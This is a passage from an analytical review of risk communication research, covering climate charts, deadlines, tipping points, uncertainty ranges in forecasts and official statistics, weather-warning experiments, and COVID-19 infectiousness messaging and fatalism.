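The temperatures combine a steady rise of 0.3 °C per winter with fluctuations of up to 0.9 °C. Both rows have a correlation with time of about 0.8. But winter 8 was as cold as winter 3, so someone reading the temperatures can easily take the mild winters for normal fluctuation. The ice record has six frozen winters in a row, then only one in the next six. If the lake used to freeze in nine winters out of ten, the chance of four open winters in a row would be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A reader will reasonably conclude that the old rate no longer holds, and may place the change around winter 7, even though the underlying warming did not speed up then.

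### Whether the chart is accurate

Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, rejected the charge of manipulation, telling Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." He said both charts show the same trend in different formats. Liu and colleagues add that they compared datasets with equivalent trends and did not select data to exaggerate the change.

Readers can still draw a false conclusion from accurate data. It would be wrong to conclude that Townsville's climate changed suddenly, but rating the impact at 7.5 instead of 6.6 is not necessarily a mistake, because the scale has no correct answer. The researchers believe that people normally underestimate gradual warming because they get used to it, and Grist cites earlier work in which people judged what is normal by the weather of the past two to eight years. If they are right, the lake chart may help readers see how large the change is but mislead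 them about how suddenly it happened. A caption saying that the winters warmed gradually could prevent that misunderstanding, though it might also weaken the chart's effect.

The choice of cut-off also affects how dramatic the change looks. With the invented temperatures above, a lake that froze below 0 °C would have stayed open only in winters 9 and 11. A lake that needed −2 °C to freeze would have frozen four times in the first six winters and never again. All three records would be true, and a campaigner could choose the most dramatic. Liu and colleagues' own comparison was fair, but they advise journalists to highlight clear shifts such as the disappearance of white Christmases, which makes this kind of selection a practical risk. Jennifer Marlon of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication told Grist that binary visuals can convey urgency but tend to lose complexity and richness.

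Dubey also says the study explains the popularity of the climate stripes, a row of coloured bands with blue for cold years and red for warm ones. That goes beyond the evidence, because the stripes were not part of the experiments and their many shades, from dark blue to dark red, show degrees of warming.

The researchers report no questions about trust, fatalism or policy support, and they leave the effect on action to future work. The lake chart is also dichotomous only for each individual winter, since viewers can see across 81 winters that the lake freezes less and less often, which is graded information. The experiments therefore do not show how people respond when a speaker divides the whole risk into a safe period and a lost one, as climate deadlines do.

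### Climate deadlines

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that, at the current rate, warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away. News outlets took the lower end of this range and reported in headlines that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. Roz Pidcock, a former head of communications for one of the IPCC's working groups, told The ORB that the 2030 date came as a surprise, because the IPCC's message had been that every bit of warming matters.

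Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, argue that a climate deadline creates an illusory cliff edge, when the impacts of climate change are more likely to be intermittent, slow and gradual. If the date passes without the expected disaster, people may become cynical and stop believing climate scientists. A deadline may also appeal only to people who are already worried and alienate the rest.

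Their other objections are political. A government facing a deadline can try to extend it, for example by letting temperatures overshoot 1.5 °C and come down later. It could also turn to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet without reducing carbon dioxide emissions. This would gain time, but somebody would later have to remove carbon from the air on a large scale. Declaring an emergency could also help justify authoritarian measures. Asayama and colleagues draw on research about how people behave when they are short of time, but they did not test deadline messages on an audience.

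The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment by Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse with more than 1,000 people. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action, another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, people who read the deadline article saw climate change as more severe, supported political action more, and felt more able to do something about climate change, both individually and together. Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign of disengagement.

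This counts against the claim that deadlines make people give up, at least right after they read about one that is still in the future. The evidence that the deadline itself raised support is weaker. The article refuting the deadline also made people feel more able to act. Only the deadline article raised support significantly above the control group, but the two articles' effects on support may have differed very little. An ordinary article about climate change might have had some of the same effect.

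Tetik and Faro (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, compared two ways of stating the same date. They sent phone notifications to 23,035 users of a news app, saying that drought would displace 700 million people either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". The click rate was 2.5% for the countdown version and 1.9% for the date version. In another experiment, 295 people chose which of two endangered species should receive a $100 donation. The share choosing Andean bears was 54% when the bears' extinction date appeared as the number of years left and 41% when it appeared as a calendar year. Because the two wordings are equivalent, this is good evidence that a countdown makes a threat feel closer, but it does not show that naming a deadline works better than naming none.

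None of these experiments tests the prediction that missed deadlines damage trust, but such deadlines do expire. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising or stayed level beyond 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) marked the end of that three-year period. In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* (2019), the economist Gernot Wagner called the later 12-year deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right", but readers who remember only the date may judge it more harshly.

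### Tipping points

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Unlike the 2030 deadline, it is meant to describe a physical change. For instance, melting could commit an ice sheet to massive loss, or the Atlantic currents that carry heat north could shut down.

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that the term "tipping point" covers very different processes. Ice sheet loss is irreversible but far too slow to count as abrupt on a human timescale, and the loss of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. A recent review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic currents anywhere between 1.4 °C and 8 °C of warming, with low confidence. There may be no single threshold, since in some climate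 models the currents collapse in one run and persist in another with identical emissions.

The language also encourages people to treat 1.5 °C as a physical boundary, although governments negotiated it as a policy target. Kopp and colleagues expect this to promote fear and "doomism", and to damage scientists' credibility if the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing obvious happens. They present these effects as hypotheses for others to test. They recommend naming the specific features of each process or using the term "potential surprises".

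Tim Lenton, who helped introduce tipping points to climate science, replied in Grist that they are real and well established, and that in his experience the term helps people understand the risk. The two sides disagree more about the label than about the dangers. Scientific American reports that Kopp's group still sees a use for the concept in public messages if scientists are clearer about definitions and uncertainties. As with the asteroid, a two-state description can be right for one ice sheet, but it is misleading when applied to the whole climate, where harm increases with every fraction of a degree.

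The few existing experiments suggest that the label has less effect than either side assumes. Bellamy (2023) cites one with 381 people. Some read that unchecked emissions would warm the planet continuously, and others read that these emissions would cause abrupt changes once the climate passed its tipping points. The second group considered abrupt changes more likely, but did not see climate change as more catastrophic or less controllable. The two groups found their texts about equally credible. Most participants were already very worried, and the texts named no particular ice sheet or current, so a more vivid message might have had a stronger effect.

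*Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) tested longer texts on 851 Norwegians, only 13% of whom could give a correct example or feature of a tipping point beforehand. Reading about tipping points raised average concern by 0.09 on a five-point scale, while a general text about climate change did not change it. After reading, the two groups differed by a d of 0.14, or about 0.08 after adjusting for their earlier answers. *An Up-HILL Battle* (Macneill, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites this study among others for its claim that there is no evidence that tipping-point messages increase risk perception, efficacy beliefs or action. That claim is slightly too strong for risk perception, but the increase is too small to support the hope that the term "tipping point" would transform public concern.

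Evidence of fatalism comes from a survey of 287 people at the University of East Anglia, described by Bellamy, in which tipping points produced a strong narrative of helplessness and societal collapse. The survey shows that some people think about tipping points this way, but not that the term made them more fatalistic than another description would have. Bellamy also cites a study of 404 people who saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which the Atlantic currents shut down. Their concern about climate change rose, but they came to see abrupt changes as less likely and further away. Apparently, a vivid depiction of a catastrophe can make people worry more about the general risk while making that particular catastrophe harder to believe.

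## Single figures compared with ranges and probabilities

Scientists and officials often leave out uncertainty because they expect that stating it will reduce trust in them. Most experiments on this compare a single figure with the same figure plus a range or a caveat. A single figure, such as a 4-foot rise in sea level, lies on a scale and so isn't dichotomous framing, but it makes the future look more settled than it is. The experiments vary one part of graded framing, the stated uncertainty. Unlike the research on lake charts and countdowns, they measure trust directly.

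### Sea-level forecasts

In an experiment published in 2019, Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues gave forecasts of sea level rise to a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. According to Stanford, where Krosnick is a professor, each person read one of three versions. The first gave only the most likely figure, a rise of about 4 feet over the next 100 years. The second added a worst case, and the third added both a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot.

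Adding both ends of the range to the single figure raised the share of people who reported high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. If about half of those who read only the single figure reported high trust, the increase equals a standardised difference of about 0.2. People who read the full range were also more accepting of the forecast, and the findings held regardless of education or party.

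Howe's essay on the study, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, adds that these readers considered sea level rise a more serious problem, so the range did not lead them to dismiss the risk. It may have alarmed them because it mentioned 7 feet, which readers of the single figure never saw. The version with only a worst case could help test this, but Stanford gives no separate result for it.

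Half of the participants also read that storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise "worse in unpredictable ways". This admission eliminated the gain in trust, and the share reporting high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who had read only the single figure.

Howe argues that people who hear that tomorrow's high will be 67°F do not expect exactly 67°F, so a scientist who gives a range for the next century is admitting uncertainty the audience already assumes. The range also has limits, so readers can conclude that scientists know enough to rule out 10 feet. The storm surge statement has no limits and may suggest that the earlier figures matter less than they seemed to. Howe advises scientists to highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds and not to overwhelm people with factors that nobody can quantify.

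But besides adding uncertainty with no stated limits, the storm surge statement introduced a new danger that could only increase the damage. Some readers may have lost trust because the message sounded alarmist. A statement that storm surge could raise water a further 5 to 15 feet above the usual level (invented figures) would add the same danger with limits. If trust stayed high with that version, the original statement's lack of limits would be the likely cause of the lost trust.

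The exact sizes of the gain and the loss are also less certain than their direction. If the researchers divided the sample equally among the six combinations of forecast and admission, each group had about 196 people, and a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Statistical adjustment or pooling of groups can narrow this margin.

### Ranges and vague caveats in official statistics

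Van der Bles and colleagues tested the use of ranges with statistics about the present and recent past. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and one with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. The first experiment used the number of unemployed people in the UK, the number of tigers in India and the rise in global temperature since 1880. For unemployment, everyone read an estimate of 1,484,000. One group also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, while another read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

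On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the plain figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. Only the vague statement lowered it significantly (d = 0.75). This drop was much larger than the drop in source trust described earlier. The range did not reduce source trust at all.

The vague statement may do more damage because it leaves readers to imagine the size of the error. The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, but people who read the vague statement rated the figure as far more uncertain than those who saw the range. The next experiment partly tested this explanation by halving or doubling the width of the range, and by changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, and they mattered less than whether people saw a range or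 a vague statement. Apparently people noticed the range but could not tell whether it was wide.

Small changes in format can also affect trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "±99,000" after the figure significantly reduced trust in it, but adding the equivalent "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not. This is an example of equivalence framing, though the difference may be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, on migration from the EU, neither format significantly reduced trust; only the vague statement did. Hedges such as "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust in either experiment, but they also did not convey to readers that the number was uncertain.

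The BBC experiment used a real article from October 2019, which reported that unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some readers saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They considered the number slightly more uncertain than readers of the plain version did (d = 0.19), but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist about as much. The range included the earlier rate of 3.8%, so an attentive reader could have doubted whether unemployment had risen. These readers had chosen to answer a survey and already thought well of the statisticians (they rated their competence 5.4 out of 7), so the result may not hold for a source that people distrust.

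Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the statistics were more frightening and governments were using them to justify restrictions. Between March and May 2020, 10,519 people in 12 countries read the hospital figure described earlier, either alone, with its range or with the vague statement. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and did not significantly affect trust in its source. The vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. These effects varied little between countries, although the range reduced trust more in South Korea than elsewhere.

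The other experiment tested whether people treat forecasts differently from current figures. In May 2020, 2,309 people in the UK read either that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week or that about 591 a day would die in the coming week. The ranges were 439 to 698 for the past week and 371 to 1,081 for the coming week. Neither range significantly reduced trust in the number or its source. The vague statement reduced trust in the number but, unlike in the 12-country experiment, not in the source. People saw the forecast as more uncertain than the current figure when they read it alone or with a range, but they did not trust it less. The researchers used real figures whose ranges differed in width, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of presenting a forecast.

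The table gives each result as a standardised difference in trust, or the nearest equivalent, relative to groups that read only the single figure. A minus sign means lower trust.

| Experiments | Range: trust in number | Range: trust in source | Vague statement: trust in number | Vague statement: trust in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments combined | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.55 | −0.21 |
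| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | not significant | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | not significant | not significant | −0.25 | not significant |

A difference of −0.55 means that about 71% of people who read the vague statement trusted the number less than the average reader of the plain figure did. For a difference of −0.15, the share is 56%.

A small loss of trust in the number is not necessarily a failure. As van der Bles and colleagues point out, people who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be wrong have good reason to rely on it a little less when they learn that it might be. A speaker who wants to be accurate should accept that loss. Losing trust in the source would be harder to justify, since the statisticians have only reported their margin of error. Ranges rarely seem to reduce trust in the source, however.

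People can react to ranges in opposite ways even when the average effect is close to zero. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic on environmental health risks. Across several of these studies, between 25% and 49% of participants thought ranges suggested honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% thought they suggested dishonesty and incompetence. In an experiment cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists in general than those who saw a single number.

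### Why ranges might help distant forecasts

Howe and colleagues found that a range increased trust, but none of the experiments by van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues did. The time horizon may explain the difference. People may think a statistical office should know how many people are out of work, but nobody can know the exact sea level in 100 years, so a single figure for it may sound overconfident.

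Two questionnaires in LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), fit this explanation. Respondents read that temperatures would rise by 3°F and the sea by 6 inches above their 20th-century averages. Half also read that there was a 90% chance of temperatures rising by 2°F to 4°F, and a 90% chance of the sea rising by 3 to 9 inches. Among 806 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the ranges raised trust in the temperature forecast from 3.47 to 3.66 on a six-point scale, and trust in the sea-level forecast by the same amount. The standardised difference was only about 0.14, and the ranges did not make this group more concerned.

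Readers of a weather blog, who answered the other questionnaire, also reported higher trust with ranges. Each person saw only one target year, from 2015 to 2100, and was asked for the lowest and highest values that would not surprise them. Those who read about later years gave wider ranges. The association was weak, but it suggests that people expect distant forecasts to be less certain without being told.

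LeClerc offers another explanation for why a range gains trust. A range is more likely than a single figure to include the reader's own guess, so it contradicts fewer people. Someone who expects 2°F of warming disagrees with a forecast of 3°F but not with one of 2°F to 4°F.

### Forecasts that people act on repeatedly

The readers in these experiments never learned whether a forecast was right, whereas people who follow weather forecasts do find out, and they also make decisions that depend on the weather. LeClerc, whose thesis Susan Joslyn supervised at the University of Washington, studied such decisions with a computer game in which students manage a road maintenance company.

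Each of the game's 120 days begins with a forecast of the overnight low. The player can pay $1,000 to salt the roads or do nothing, but doing nothing costs $6,000 if the temperature falls to freezing. The average cost of doing nothing is the probability of freezing multiplied by $6,000, so salting pays when

probability of freezing × $6,000 > $1,000

which means a probability above one in six, or about 17%. At a 25% chance of freezing, for example, doing nothing costs $1,500 on average and salting costs $1,000. Players who ended the game with enough money won small cash prizes.

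In the first experiment, 304 students received one of four kinds of forecast. One group saw only a temperature, such as 35°F. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The last group saw the temperature and yes-or-no advice from a computer system that applied the 17% rule correctly. This advice was dichotomous, although the risk behind it was graded.

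The results below come from students who started with the more accurate forecasts. The loss is how much worse their decisions were than the best possible ones, on average per day. Students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the forecasts to help them decide.

| Forecast | Average loss per day | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and yes-or-no advice | $293 | 2.21 |
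| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and number of days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

The percentage raised trust by a standardised difference of about 0.65 compared with the temperature alone, and the number of days raised it by nearly 1. These effects are far larger than any effect of ranges on readers of a single text. Students in the game could use the probability to save money, and they could see why a forecast of 35°F was sometimes followed by frost. But they rated the usefulness of the forecasts rather than the honesty of the forecasters, so the result is only weak evidence about source trust.

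The advice would have led to the best decisions if the students had followed it. Most didn't, and on average they stopped following it after three days. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained to some students how the computer calculated its advice and told others that following it would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation raised trust or reduced losses. In a third experiment, students who received both advice and a probability made better decisions than students who saw only a temperature. LeClerc suggests that people want to apply their own tolerance for risk, which advice alone doesn't allow.

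Probabilities also reduced the losses from bad forecasts. For half of the game, LeClerc raised the typical forecast error from about 3°F to 6.5°F. Students who saw only temperatures then lost $521 a day instead of $140, while those given percentages lost $355 instead of $91. If frost follows a forecast of 35°F, the forecast looks like a mistake unless the forecaster also gave a 40% chance of frost.

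When the inaccurate forecasts came first, however, neither decisions nor trust differed significantly between the formats. Across all formats, average trust rose from 2.02 to 2.36 when accurate forecasts followed, compared with 2.86 for accurate forecasts among students who had seen them first. LeClerc concludes that lost trust could not be regained, although the ratings did recover slightly. Early errors clearly had a lasting effect, and giving probabilities did not prevent it.

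### False alarms

People who hear repeated warnings of disasters that never come may stop listening. A warning service can reduce false alarms by waiting until a disaster is more probable, but it will then miss more of the disasters that do happen. Alternatively, it can keep warning early and state the probability.

LeClerc compared these strategies in another version of the salting game with 388 students. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) later published the experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. The penalty was now $5,000, so salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The computer advised salting once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing.

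Even the best rule, which used a 20% threshold, produced mostly false alarms. The computer advised salting on 45 of the 60 nights, and there was no freeze on 29 of these (64%). Frequent false alarms are unavoidable when precautions are cheap and the damage is severe. When a warning correctly gives a 20% risk of freezing, there will be no freeze in four cases out of five, so a listener who treats each warning as a prediction will think a well-run service is usually wrong.

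The cry-wolf effect was small. Trust rose and decisions improved as false alarms became less common, but at the 40% threshold so many frosts were missed that decisions got slightly worse. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, without giving probabilities, made no significant difference to trust, decisions or how closely students followed the advice. Adding the probability at the 20% threshold improved decisions and made students follow the advice more closely. It also raised trust from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale, though this increase was only marginally significant.

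PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) concludes that the public is more likely to trust and comply with warnings that give a probability. The experiment supports this for students, average age 19, who risked play money and a few dollars in prizes. It covered a narrow range of false alarm rates, from 53% to 68%. Comparing a service that is usually right with one that is usually wrong might well show a stronger cry-wolf effect.

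Evidence from real storms is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to evacuate. LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane would do so again. In other research, past false alarms contributed to decisions to stay. Dire warnings don't guarantee that people will leave either. As Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned of "certain death", and 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed. This does not show that the wording backfired, because nobody knows how many would have stayed after a milder warning.

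### When a probability makes people less careful

Probabilities did not improve every decision. In the first salting experiment, when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who were shown the probability chose to salt less often than those who were not. Salting was the right choice on those nights, but a chance of about one in five may have seemed too small to justify the cost.

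LeClerc studied this problem further using a rare and more expensive danger, a temperature of 0°F or below. Protection cost $2,000 and the penalty was $12,000, so the threshold was again 17%. On one critical night, different groups faced a 10%, 17%, 24% or 31% chance of extreme cold. Some students saw only the expected temperature, while some also saw the probability. Others learned how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night, such as 13.5 times greater for the 31% chance.

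| Chance of extreme cold | Bought protection: temperature only | Bought protection: with probability | Bought protection: with relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (not worth it) | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

When the chance of extreme cold was 31%, only 29% of the students who knew the probability bought protection, although the expected loss was almost twice the cost. Those who saw only the forecast of 2°F probably noticed how close it was to 0°F. Students who saw the relative odds bought protection most often, but 41% of them also bought it when it wasn't worth the price. Each percentage comes from about 24 students making one decision, so the figures are imprecise, but the gap between the formats is large.

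This is the strongest evidence in the weather research against the idea that giving a probability always improves decisions. On ordinary nights in the same game, students with probabilities made the best choices and trusted the forecasts most. Yet they neglected a danger that justified action despite being unlikely. A speaker can therefore earn trust with an honest probability and still fail to persuade people to take a worthwhile precaution. Adding advice to the probability may help, as it did for ordinary frosts, but LeClerc did not test the combination on extreme cold.

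### Readers who already agree

The opposite reactions Johnson and Slovic found may depend on whether people want the information to be true. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted that a caveat would lower trust among readers who already agreed with the evidence and raise it among those who did not.

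In the first experiment, 601 Americans said how safe they believed COVID-19 vaccines to be. They were then randomly assigned to read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that there was no link. Half of each group also read that the evidence was uncertain and why. A second experiment with 1,001 people used the same design for the claim that hurricanes had become more frequent in the US since 1900. Because of the random assignment, people with the same prior belief could see evidence that either confirmed or contradicted it.

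Without a caveat about uncertainty, people trusted the information much more when it agreed with their beliefs. The standardised slope was 0.58 in the vaccine experiment, where 0 would mean that agreement made no difference to trust. Adding the caveat reduced the slope to 0.24. In the hurricane experiment it fell from 0.50 to 0.10, so people on both sides trusted the version with the caveat about equally. Trust in the source followed the same pattern. The caveat barely changed average trust in the information, because lower trust among people who agreed with it offset higher trust among those who did not.

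In the hurricane experiment, this happened whether people read that hurricanes had increased or that they had not. In the vaccine experiment, it happened only among people who read that there was no link. Dries and colleagues suspect that the group who read that there was a link included too few people with strong views to show the effect.

In the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, by contrast, a caveat affected people who disliked immigration no differently from people who liked it, although those who disliked it trusted the figures less. Dries and colleagues suggest that the figures were not controversial enough. A net figure of 101,000 migrants does not obviously support either side, whereas a statement that vaccines do or do not cause paralysis does. The two vaccine and hurricane experiments also used only verbal caveats, so it is unclear whether a numeric range would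 have the same effect on readers with strong views.

People may trust a statement more when its author is less sure of it because it then conflicts less with what they already believe. In the hurricane experiment, people who disagreed with the evidence felt that it fitted their own view better once it came with a caveat. LeClerc similarly suggests that a range gains trust by including the reader's own guess. If so, the extra trust does not mean that sceptics have come closer to accepting the evidence, since they may only have found less in it to object to.

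People who believed that vaccines were safe had less trust in the statement that there was no link to Bell's palsy when it came with a caveat, but the caveat also made them more likely to think that a link existed. Someone who looked only at their trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that they had dismissed the message.

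## Estimates of COVID-19 infectiousness and fatalism

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, Akesson and colleagues found that a higher estimate of the virus's infectiousness made people slightly less careful, the opposite of what most people would expect. They compared two messages that each gave a single figure, one low and one high, so the experiment varied the size of the estimate but not the number of outcomes or the stated certainty.

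### Correcting exaggerated beliefs

From 26 to 29 March 2020, days after the UK went into lockdown, the researchers surveyed 3,610 people in the US and UK through an online panel. A third read on a poster that, according to studies, a person with the virus infects two others on average. Another third saw the same poster with five instead of two, and the rest saw no poster. Both figures came from real research, and expert estimates at the time ranged from one to six. Each poster also had a diagram of the virus being passed on three times, which leads to 8 new cases in the last round if everyone infects two people and 125 if everyone infects five.

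Half of the participants gave their own estimate beforehand, on a slider from 0 to 100. The average was 28, more than four times the highest expert estimate. Their answers also implied that about 11% of people who caught the virus would die, while official US estimates ranged from 1.8% to 3.4%. The slider may have encouraged high answers, and many people chose 100.

The posters only partly corrected these beliefs. Afterwards, the average estimate was 29 among people who saw no poster, 26 among those told that one patient infects five people, and 21 among those told two. The most common answer in each poster group was the figure on its poster, but 46% of those told five and 61% of those told two still thought that one patient infects more than six people. The researchers do not report asking whether participants trusted the poster, but many evidently did not accept or understand its figure.

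Participants then said how likely they were to take three precautions over the next week, and in two months' time if the outbreak continued. Among those given the estimate of two, 93.7% said they would probably avoid people at high risk, such as the over-70s, in two months' time. The share was 2.6 percentage points lower among those given the estimate of five. For frequent handwashing, the share was 98.4% in the first group and 1.3 points lower in the second. Willingness to work from home was also lower in the second group, but not significantly.

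### Random assignment as an instrument for belief

These differences show the effect of the posters. Akesson and colleagues also wanted the effect of the beliefs, which a correlation between belief and willingness could not show. They therefore used random assignment as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes beliefs but has no other connection with the outcome. In its simplest form, the calculation for avoiding people at high risk in two months' time is:

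difference in willingness ÷ difference in belief = −2.55 points ÷ 5.1 people = −0.5 points per person

For each additional person they believed a patient would infect, participants became about 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid people at high risk and 0.26 points less likely to say they would wash their hands.

According to Vilfort and Zhang's *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023), this method requires assignment to be independent of people's characteristics and existing beliefs, which randomisation ensures, and to affect their actions only through the belief in question. Akesson and colleagues left the group without a poster out of this calculation because seeing any poster could change people's answers by reminding them of the virus. However, a diagram ending in 125 cases may also be more frightening than one ending in 8. Vilfort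 and Zhang warn that emotional reactions can violate the second requirement unless they affect actions only by changing the belief. The posters did not significantly change how deadly people thought the virus was, which rules out an effect through that belief.

The method also assumes that nobody would give a lower estimate after reading "five" than after reading "two". If that were true, the share of answers above six would be at least as high in the group told five as in the group told two, but it was 46% in the group told five and 61% in the group told two. At least 15% of people therefore seem to give a lower estimate after reading "five". Perhaps they would accept five as believable but dismiss two as far too low.

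*Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) explains why this assumption matters. When information raises some people's beliefs and lowers others', the average change can be close to zero even if the individual changes are large. The 5.1 in the calculation may combine large changes in opposite directions, so the 0.5 points may not describe a typical person's response to a change in belief. The 2.6-point difference between the two posters is the safer result because it does not depend on this assumption.

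### Why a precaution can lose value as the risk rises

Akesson and colleagues developed a formal model to explain the result. Suppose a person has a background chance b of catching the virus even if they keep their distance, for example while shopping for food. Seeing friends adds a separate chance s. The total risk for someone who sees friends is b + s − bs, so staying away reduces it by

s(1 − b)

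The person stays away if this reduction matters more to them than the pleasure of company. Believing that the virus is more infectious raises s, which makes staying away more valuable. But it also raises b, which makes staying away less valuable, because the person will probably catch the virus anyway.

If the background risk (b) and the risk from friends (s) rise at the same rate, the reduction in risk from staying away starts to shrink once b + s exceeds 100%. Staying away lowers the risk by 21 percentage points when both are 30%, 25 points when both are 50%, and 16 points when both are 80%. In this version of the model, a higher estimate can reduce precautions only among people who think they have at least a 75% chance of infection if they socialise. That threshold falls to 50% if the background risk rises twice as fast as the risk from friends. The same reasoning applies to the risk of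 infecting someone else, such as an elderly relative.

The effect is stronger when a precaution removes only one of many exposures. For example, if someone has ten contacts, each with the same independent probability p of infecting them, avoiding one contact reduces their total risk by p(1 − p)⁹.

| Chance of infection per contact (p) | Total risk with ten contacts | Reduction from avoiding one | Reduction from avoiding nine |
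|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.9 points | 9 points |
| 5% | 40% | 3.2 points | 35 points |
| 10% | 65% | 3.9 points | 55 points |
| 30% | 97% | 1.2 points | 67 points |

If the risk of infection is 5% per contact, avoiding one of ten people lowers the total risk by 3.2 percentage points. At 30% per contact, it lowers the total by only 1.2 points, because at least one of the other nine will almost certainly pass on the virus. Someone who wrongly believes the 30% figure has a good reason to skip a small precaution. Giving up can be a reasonable response to an exaggerated risk, without the denial or avoidance that the extended parallel process model describes, and in that case the remedy is to correct the figure.

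This argument does not hold for people who can cut out nearly all contact. Avoiding nine contacts still lowers their risk by 67 points at 30% (last column), so they have no reason to give up. A lockdown also removes many contacts at once, so someone could sensibly give up small personal precautions and still support one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about policy support.

Akesson and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that people care about the whole epidemic rather than their own risk. In a standard epidemic model, reducing the number of people each patient infects from 2 to 1.9 lowers the share of the population infected at the peak by about 1.8 percentage points, but reducing it from 26 to 25.9 lowers that share by only about 0.05 points. People who think the number is 26 may conclude that their efforts hardly help anyone.

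### Weaknesses of the evidence

The model depends on people's beliefs about their own chance of infection, which differ from their beliefs about how many people one patient infects. Someone could estimate that one patient infects 28 people and still expect to avoid the virus. The registry entry for the experiment, *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19* (Akesson, 2020), lists a question about participants' own chance of catching the virus by the end of August. The paper does not report the answers, so readers cannot check whether participants were above the 75% threshold. The entry is dated a month after the survey ended, so it is not a preregistration.

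People may simply have become discouraged. The share who felt optimistic about their future was 5.3 percentage points lower among those told five than among those told two, but the researchers could not tell how much this contributed to the fall in willingness. Surveys do not show a consistent link between fatalism and fear. In Hayes and Clerk's study, more fatalistic people were more depressed but less afraid. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* reports that fear of COVID-19 was associated with more fatalism in Switzerland but was unrelated to it in Israel.

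The statistical evidence is also modest. Three of the six differences between the posters were significant at the 5% level. A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, and the smallest was about 0.02. When the researchers reweighted the sample by age, gender and location, only the difference in handwashing two months ahead remained significant at the 5% level.

People told the figure was five were not significantly less willing to take any of the precautions than people who saw no poster. People told it was two were 3.9 points more willing than the no-poster group to avoid people at high risk in two months' time. The clearest result is therefore that a low estimate slightly increased caution. The experiment did not test an alarming message in the usual sense, because even the figure of five was lower than most people's own estimate.

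The researchers measured intentions rather than behavior, and nearly all participants said they would take the two precautions that showed an effect. The researchers still estimate that if people believed each patient infects eight fewer others, the resulting increase in handwashing alone could save at least $3.7 billion worth of lives in the US. This assumes that people who say they will wash their hands more often actually do so.

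It is also unclear whether the finding would hold later in the pandemic, when people knew more about the virus and had lived with restrictions for months. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* notes that the earlier research on COVID-19 fatalism and precautions all dates from the early phase. Survey experiments still worked in that phase, however. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) reran 12 older experiments as the pandemic began. The effects were nearly always in the same direction as before but averaged 73% of their original size, perhaps because respondents were less attentive.

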